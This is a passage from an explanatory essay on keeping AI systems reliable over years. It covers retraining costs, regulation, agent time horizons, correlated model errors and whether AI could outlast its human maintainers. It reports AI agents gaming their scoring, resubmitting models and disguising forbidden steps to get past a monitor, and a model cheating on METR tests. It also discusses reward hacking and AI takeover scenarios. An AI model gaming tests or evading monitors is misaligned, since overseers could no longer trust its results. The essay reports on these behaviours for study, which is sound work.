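The formula assumes that drift is steady and that retraining restores performance completely. The second assumption fails if confirmed outcomes take d months to arrive, because even a new model is then d months out of date. The average monthly cost rises by kd, so with k at $1,000, a two-month delay adds $2,000 a month. To reduce this added cost, the hospital would have to get confirmed outcomes sooner, because no retraining schedule can remove it.

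Sudden changes violate the first assumption. A hospital that retrains its model every six months will, on average, be three months from the next update when a new virus arrives. If it retrains immediately, it may have too few cases for the model to learn from. In the Perth simulation, the dates of retraining seemed to matter as well as the interval between them.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does not assume steady drift. The method uses the records of earlier models to forecast how well the current model and a possible replacement would perform, then weighs the expected gain and its uncertainty against the cost of retraining. Organisations rarely have more than 10 to 20 earlier models to learn from, so the forecasts have to be simple. The method did better than existing ones on five real and two synthetic data sets.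 Methods that retrain whenever they detect a shift worked well when retraining was cheap, but retrained far too often when it was expensive.

The loss from keeping an old model also depends on which cases it is used on. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures this loss by the model's performance on the queries it receives. If a risk score has become unreliable only for newborns, a ward that admits only adults would gain almost nothing from retraining it.

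### What less retraining saves

Retail forecasting has unusually detailed figures for computing costs. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten types of model on daily sales at Walmart and weekly sales by online retailers. Each model forecast demand for thousands of products over a year, on retraining schedules ranging from every week to no retraining at all.

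Even without any retraining, most models' errors in forecasting the most likely sales rose by less than 5%, and on the weekly data less frequent retraining sometimes improved accuracy. Forecasts of the range of possible sales, which a shop needs to decide how much spare stock to keep, were more sensitive to how often the models were retrained. On the Walmart data, they got steadily worse, by up to 5 or 6%, as the time between retrainings increased. The Perth model's ranking also stayed accurate for longer than its probabilities did, so an organisation should choose how often to retrain based on the kind of output it uses.

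Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%. Zanotti estimates that a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 shops would spend an average of about $750,000 on computing with weekly retraining on daily data, and about $250,000 with no retraining. Demand was stable in both data sets, with no marked concept drift, so the results do not show that a retailer could have skipped retraining in the first months of the pandemic.

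These estimates leave out staff costs. Regol and colleagues list the people who collect and clean data and deploy and maintain the model, and add that any new version brings its own risks. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues mention compliance checks, which take time after every update, and the work of fitting the new model into existing software. At $150 an hour, the $20,000 in the earlier example would pay for about 133 hours of skilled work, or a little over three weeks for one person. If a retailer's computing is cheap but every release needs three weeks of checks, the checks largely determine how often the retailer should retrain its model.

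### When another company owns the model

Many organisations now use language models that run on a provider's computers. The provider trains the model and keeps the service running, which saves its customers much of the work. But it also decides when to retire a version, and customers then have to move to another one even if their task hasn't changed.

Providers that retire old versions can force a customer to update more often than it would choose to. Suppose checking and adjusting a hospital's assistant for a new version costs $20,000, and k is only $100 because the hospital's guidelines rarely change. The cheapest schedule is to update every 20 months, at an average cost of $2,000 a month. If the provider retires versions every 10 months, the cost rises to $2,500 a month.

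A model that is better overall can still be worse at a particular job. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma this creates for companies that have adapted a general model to a field such as law or medicine. Keeping the old model limits them to its general ability, but moving to a new one means rebuilding the specialised abilities they had added. The survey examined more than 20 industrial models and found that developers rarely package the steps of an update for reuse.

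Customers who only write instructions for a hosted model have a milder version of this problem, because they adjusted those instructions to the old version's behavior. If an agent keeps notes, the new model may also lose facts that the old one preserved, as happened with one kind of memory in AgingBench.

An average score is a poor basis for accepting the replacement. Suppose the old version answers 460 of a hospital's 500 saved questions correctly and the new one answers 470. The new version might have corrected 30 answers and introduced 20 new errors. A difference of 10 is only 1.4 standard deviations here, so chance could easily account for the overall gain. But the hospital still has to read the 20 new errors, because one of them could involve a dangerous dose.

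Jiang and colleagues recommend releasing an update only after assessing the risk of such regressions, preparing to revert it, and recording what changed, why, and who approved it. Customers of a hosted model can return to an old version only while it is still available. Running a model with published weights on their own computers would let them keep a version indefinitely, but they would have to maintain the hardware, and the frozen model would become increasingly out of date.

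### What the law requires after release

Some of this work is compulsory for medical devices, which can include software that predicts a patient's risk. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. In the United States, manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused.

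Rules that require approval for changes can discourage updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test them, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could cover retraining a risk score every quarter, but probably not an unforeseen emergency repair. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

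The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers will need a plan for monitoring performance after release and will have to report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems will have to monitor them and normally keep their automatic logs for at least six months. The Act also allows for changes the provider planned and documented in advance. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

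These laws set no general limit on how much accuracy a model may lose or how old it may become. Incident reports are also a weak check on gradual decline. If a score underestimates every patient's risk by a few points, some patients will get help later than they should, but doctors may never be able to trace any one delay to the score.

### Can AI systems do the maintenance?

Software already handles some upkeep on its own. LEAP, for example, retrains every night on records of computing jobs. Faults that ordinary retraining does not remove are harder to repair, because somebody has to work out a new method. Zhang, Sleight and Benton reported in *A3* (March 2026) that an agent could reduce several safety faults in language models with "minimal human intervention".

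A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in language models, including deception, unsupported claims and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents at a time worked on one fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote the code, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes.

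A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the fault. Each score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so raising a result from 60% to 90% scored 75%. The program combined the scores using their geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. It also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

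The agents reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, so the repairs extended to new examples of the same fault. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that agents developed against a single test did not generalise, so the agents needed varied tests.

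The agents' best method also beat the best proposal from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, on all seven faults that the researchers covered. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results, so people may not be needed to choose the method.

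Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours, though this excludes the computers used for training and the people who set up the experiment.

### What people still did

The agents worked mostly on the middle of the upkeep cycle, after people had found the faults and decided how to measure them.

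| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the faults and the models to repair | People |
| Choose and validate the tests | People |
| Decide which other abilities to protect | People |
| Propose methods, prepare data and write code | Agents |
| Approve code before training | A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8, with rules that people wrote |
| Score the trained models | A separate program |
| Look for cheating afterwards | AI monitors, with Claude Opus 4.8 confirming each case |

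The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. Others imitated a test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, because the main monitor and the agents were the same model and might share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since the model's intentions still tended to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

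In a separate test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the agent improved the model using the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. The agent had to work on all ten faults together, since repairing one can make another worse, much as Sculley and colleagues would have predicted.

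The agents could make so many attempts because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect progress to be slower on faults that appear only after days of work. If a fault showed up only in a month of hospital outcomes, 150 attempts made one after another would take more than twelve years. Old records could speed this up, but only if they still described current patients and treatments.

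Faults without a good test are a more basic problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent intends harm. Chen and colleagues accept that their task is easier to check. The risk score is open to such an error because nurses give extra care to patients with high scores, which makes those patients look safer in the records than they were. An agent could retrain the score on these records, pass every test drawn from them, and still lower the scores of the patients who most need attention.

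## What this means for reliability over years

Upkeep costs money every month, and its benefit consists mostly of failures that never happen. A small calculation shows how large that benefit can be. Suppose the hospital's risk score fails when its predictions become so poor that nurses would do better without it. Its hazard rate is the chance of failure per month, given no failure so far. Take an invented rate of

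h(t) = 0.01 + 0.01t,

where t is the number of months since the last upkeep. The constant part covers accidents that can happen at any time, such as a broken data feed. The growing part covers the widening difference between the model's training data and current patients.

The chance of no failure is e^(−A), where A is the hazard added up over the whole period. Over 24 months without upkeep, A = 0.01 × 24 + 0.01 × 24² ÷ 2 = 3.12, which leaves a 4% chance of no failure. If staff reset t to zero every month, each month adds 0.015 to A, so A is 0.36 over the 24 months and the chance of no failure is 70%.

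### How good the upkeep has to be

Upkeep rarely makes a system as good as new, and an update can introduce new faults. The table applies the same hazard rate to less complete upkeep, where "complete" upkeep resets t to zero.

| Upkeep over 24 months | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Monthly, removing half of the ageing since the last upkeep | 18% |
| Monthly and complete, but each update has a 5% chance of causing a failure | 21% |
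| Monthly and complete for a year, then none | 36% |
| Every three months and complete, with the same 5% risk per update | 38% |
| Monthly, removing half of all the ageing so far | 56% |
| Monthly and complete | 70% |

Of the two schedules that remove half of the ageing, one gives three times the chance of the other. If staff deal only with what changed in the past month, whatever they miss stays in the system and amounts to almost a year of ageing by the last month. If they also go back to older problems, the ageing left after each round of upkeep never exceeds one month's worth.

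When updates are risky, quarterly updates work better than monthly ones. The risk is real, although the 5% figure is invented. Waymo's cars, for example, began passing school buses after an update meant to improve their predictions. A hospital whose updates are risky should probably test them more thoroughly before making them more often.

Even with complete monthly upkeep, the chance of no failure over ten years is only 17%. If upkeep removed the growing part of the hazard altogether, the chance would still be only 30%, because the constant part would remain. Repairs might reduce the constant part too, as they do when reliability grows. Unless they do, a hospital that plans to use a score for a decade should expect it to fail at some point and prepare to detect the failure and recover from it.

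### The half-life of an AI agent

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has measured how often they fail at software tasks and recorded how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

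2^(−t/H),

where H is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks. A long task might behave like this if it consists of many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the whole. Ord noted that the pattern would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

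The formula predicts horizons at other success rates from the 50% horizon, H. The 80% horizon is H × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.322H, and the 99% horizon is about H/69. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in 2026 and measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If H is 16 hours, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a measured 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

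That difference alone does not refute the formula, because H is very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. It also gives the model's 50% horizon from METR's data file as 17.4 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. Across that interval, the formula predicts an 80% horizon from 2.7 to 17.7 hours.

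The other recent models on Metavert's list make the formula look worse.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
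| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

All six measured values are below the prediction. METR used the same tasks and the same type of fitted curve for every model, so these are not six independent tests, but older models show the same pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. The headline figure, the 50% horizon, can therefore mislead a buyer. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons are almost the same.

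### Does the risk fall during a task?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

2^(−(t/H)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6 and H at 16 hours, the predicted 80% horizon is 2.4 hours, so the measured value for Mythos Preview lies between this prediction and the one for a constant hazard.

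The choice of curve matters most for work that needs high reliability. If a system completes 16-hour tasks half the time (H = 16 hours), its 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, is 14 minutes if k is 1 and about 50 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord reports that it gives 99% horizons twenty times as long. He concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

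The overall hazard can fall even if no single task gets safer over time. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the other half. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The hazard falls from 25% in the first hour to about 17% in the second because many of the harder tasks have already failed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

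In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curves, however precise, cannot show whether the hazard is constant or falls during a task, and so uses repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls, the two-hour run should succeed more often, because its second hour is safer than its first. Zhao found no clear sign of this in any model. In the older of METR's two data sets, the five strongest models showed the opposite pattern, as if the hazard rose. The newer data set gave a similar result for most strong models, but not when Zhao kept only tasks on which people had been timed.

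Zhao's test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks resemble longer versions of short ones. If tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent, the hazard will seem to rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes late in a task than early on. Experiments that lengthen the same task avoid this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs at different lengths, and a constant hazard fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success dropped more abruptly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. But the researchers compared the constant hazard only with a sudden threshold and a straight line, not with Hamilton's falling hazard.

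### Two years of service is not a two-year task

None of these horizons measures how long an agent can run unattended. METR says this, and adds that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. A task that takes a person 16 hours could take an agent a few hours, and the world barely changes in that time.

A hospital assistant in service for two years performs many short tasks, so its reliability is better calculated from the number of tasks than from the length of service. If it handles 100 requests a day and gets 99.9% of them right, it makes a mistake about every ten days. METR would similarly count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Putting the full two years, or 17,520 hours, into Ord's formula with H at 16 hours gives a chance of success of about 1 in 10³³⁰, which is meaningless because the assistant can get one answer wrong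 and the next one right.

METR's tasks also leave out the part of the hazard that grows over time. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and fixed scoring, and stays the same whenever the agent attempts it. But a treatment guideline may change between January and June, and an assistant with a very long horizon could still follow the January version.

### Failures that nobody notices

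The hazard calculation treats each failure as an event that someone notices, but the harm depends heavily on how long a failure lasts before anyone does. Suppose a risk score works for an average of 40 months between failures. If staff notice and repair each failure within a week, the score is failing 0.6% of the time. If they take six months, the share is 13%. At 10,000 admissions a year, a single failure affects about 190 patients in the first case and 5,000 in the second, although the hazard rate is the same. Working to detect failures faster may therefore be more worthwhile than working to make them rarer, particularly for a system whose most common faults have already been fixed.

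Failures are hardest to notice when the output looks like success. Metavert cites a METR report on tests from early 2026 in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. An organisation that relied on the automatic score would have accepted those runs. Longer tasks also tend to produce more work to check, so the results that most need review take the most effort to review.

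### Failures that every copy shares

An average failure rate does not show whether failures happen together. Suppose a thousand hospitals each have a 1% chance that their risk score fails in a given month. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals are affected in a typical month, and their neighbours can help. If all thousand use the same model and a single cause makes it fail everywhere, most months pass without a failure, but about once every eight years the score fails at every hospital at once. The average is ten failures a month in both cases, but a supplier with enough staff to help ten hospitals would be overwhelmed in the second, much as Waymo's remote workers were during the San Francisco power cut.

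*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), citing theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, states that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. This holds when their inputs are identical. But the same version of Epic's sepsis model performed very differently at different hospitals, so a shared model can fail at one site while working at another.

Running a model again gives limited protection against its errors. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would not help with the tasks it always fails. If it has an independent 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would succeed on half of all tasks with one attempt and on 62.5% with at least one of three attempts. If every task had an independent 50%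 chance on each attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed on 87.5% of tasks.

Using models from different companies improves reliability less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

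Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared weakness. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement needs a baseline, and that ignoring how hard the questions are can make independent models look dependent. Kim and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting only cases where both models are wrong, but one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both give the right answer would count as sharing an error, which might partly explain why accurate models seem to agree more. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

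Shared errors can also make failures harder to notice. Kim and colleagues had some of the models judge the others' answers. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. A hospital that uses one language model to check another should therefore test the checker on cases that people have answered.

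The same study simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error. But if one model misjudges an applicant, the applicant's chance of a fair result elsewhere is much lower than it would be if employers judged independently.

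### Could an AI system outlast its maintainers?

If AI systems decay without upkeep and people provide that upkeep, a system that lost its maintainers would eventually stop working. AI Impacts, a research group, uses this argument against a scenario in which a powerful AI suddenly kills everyone. AI systems need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on a few specialised companies in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads. An AI that killed the people who do this work would probably destroy itself too.

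Such an AI might work out how to do all this alone. AI Impacts replies that the AI could not be confident of success without practice, and that people would spot an AI making chips or running a power grid more easily than one concealing its aims. The AI could also persuade or force people to help, but it would need many specialists in many countries to cooperate. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares about its own survival.

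A system can outlast the average lifetime of its chips. Suppose chips fail at random, after six years on average, and the system needs only 1% of the chips it started with. It would take almost 28 years for that few to remain. The power supply would probably fail much sooner, so the system's lifetime depends more on the weakest part of its infrastructure than on its chips.

A more direct reply is that AI may take over the upkeep. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone for this in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026): a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. She thought reaching it was plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she debated the milestone with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and self-driving cars. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance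 at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he thought it might never happen.

Much of their disagreement is about repair. Lee pointed out that a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to return to the factory every week is of little use. He also thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. A robot that does 99% of a job in a remote mine still needs a person nearby for the remaining 1%. He estimated that an AI-run society would depend on at least millions of people.

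Cotra expected companies to train AI on this unwritten knowledge because the work is valuable. She also expected future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error, and saw the robots' limited intelligence as a bigger obstacle than their bodies. If she is right, software progress could bring self-sufficiency closer quite quickly. Anthropic's agents have already repaired faults in other models, but people chose the faults and the tests, and the agents did not repair physical equipment such as a power station.

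Automated maintenance would not necessarily remove the risk of shared failure. If the maintenance systems use the same model as the systems they maintain, they may miss the faults they share. All of them might run well for years and then encounter a problem that none of them can detect.

Dependence on people is also weak protection against harm, because a system can do harm before it decays. AI Impacts concedes that an AI could destroy humanity and itself together, which it compares to murder-suicide. In the hazard calculation, a system without any upkeep still has an even chance of working for almost 11 months, and a less extreme harmful action may take only hours.

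### When safety behaviour meets new conditions

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, stay within their instructions and report their work honestly. Models learn these habits from examples, so distribution shift can affect them too. Suppose the hospital's assistant must never change a dose without a doctor's approval, and it passes all 3,000 tests in which nurses type requests. It probably breaks the rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests.

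A year later, the assistant receives 1,000 requests a day, and 10 of them come from a new scheduling program whose messages look quite different from a nurse's. If the assistant wrongly carries out 10% of the program's requests, it makes one unauthorised change a day. Its weights haven't changed, and the old test results are still correct for requests from nurses.

Jin and Lee argue more generally that one-off safety tests ignore changes in the environment, and that models nobody continues to challenge can drift into harmful habits such as reward hacking, where they earn a high score without doing the intended task. For a frozen model, only the conditions can drift, but a system that updates itself can also learn bad habits. In several experiments, further training on harmless tasks has weakened safety behaviour. Jin and Lee do not measure how quickly safety behaviour deteriorates in use.

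In a June 2026 METR test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not give a reliable estimate of its time horizon, according to Metavert. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

The test does not show that unfamiliar conditions caused the cheating. The model may have learned to cheat during training on tasks much like METR's, in which case it would also cheat in familiar conditions. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to give one frozen model matched familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, and compare how often it cheats on each. A hospital can do something similar on a small scale by repeating its safety tests whenever the assistant gets a new tool, a new kind of user or a new source of messages, even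 if the model has not changed.
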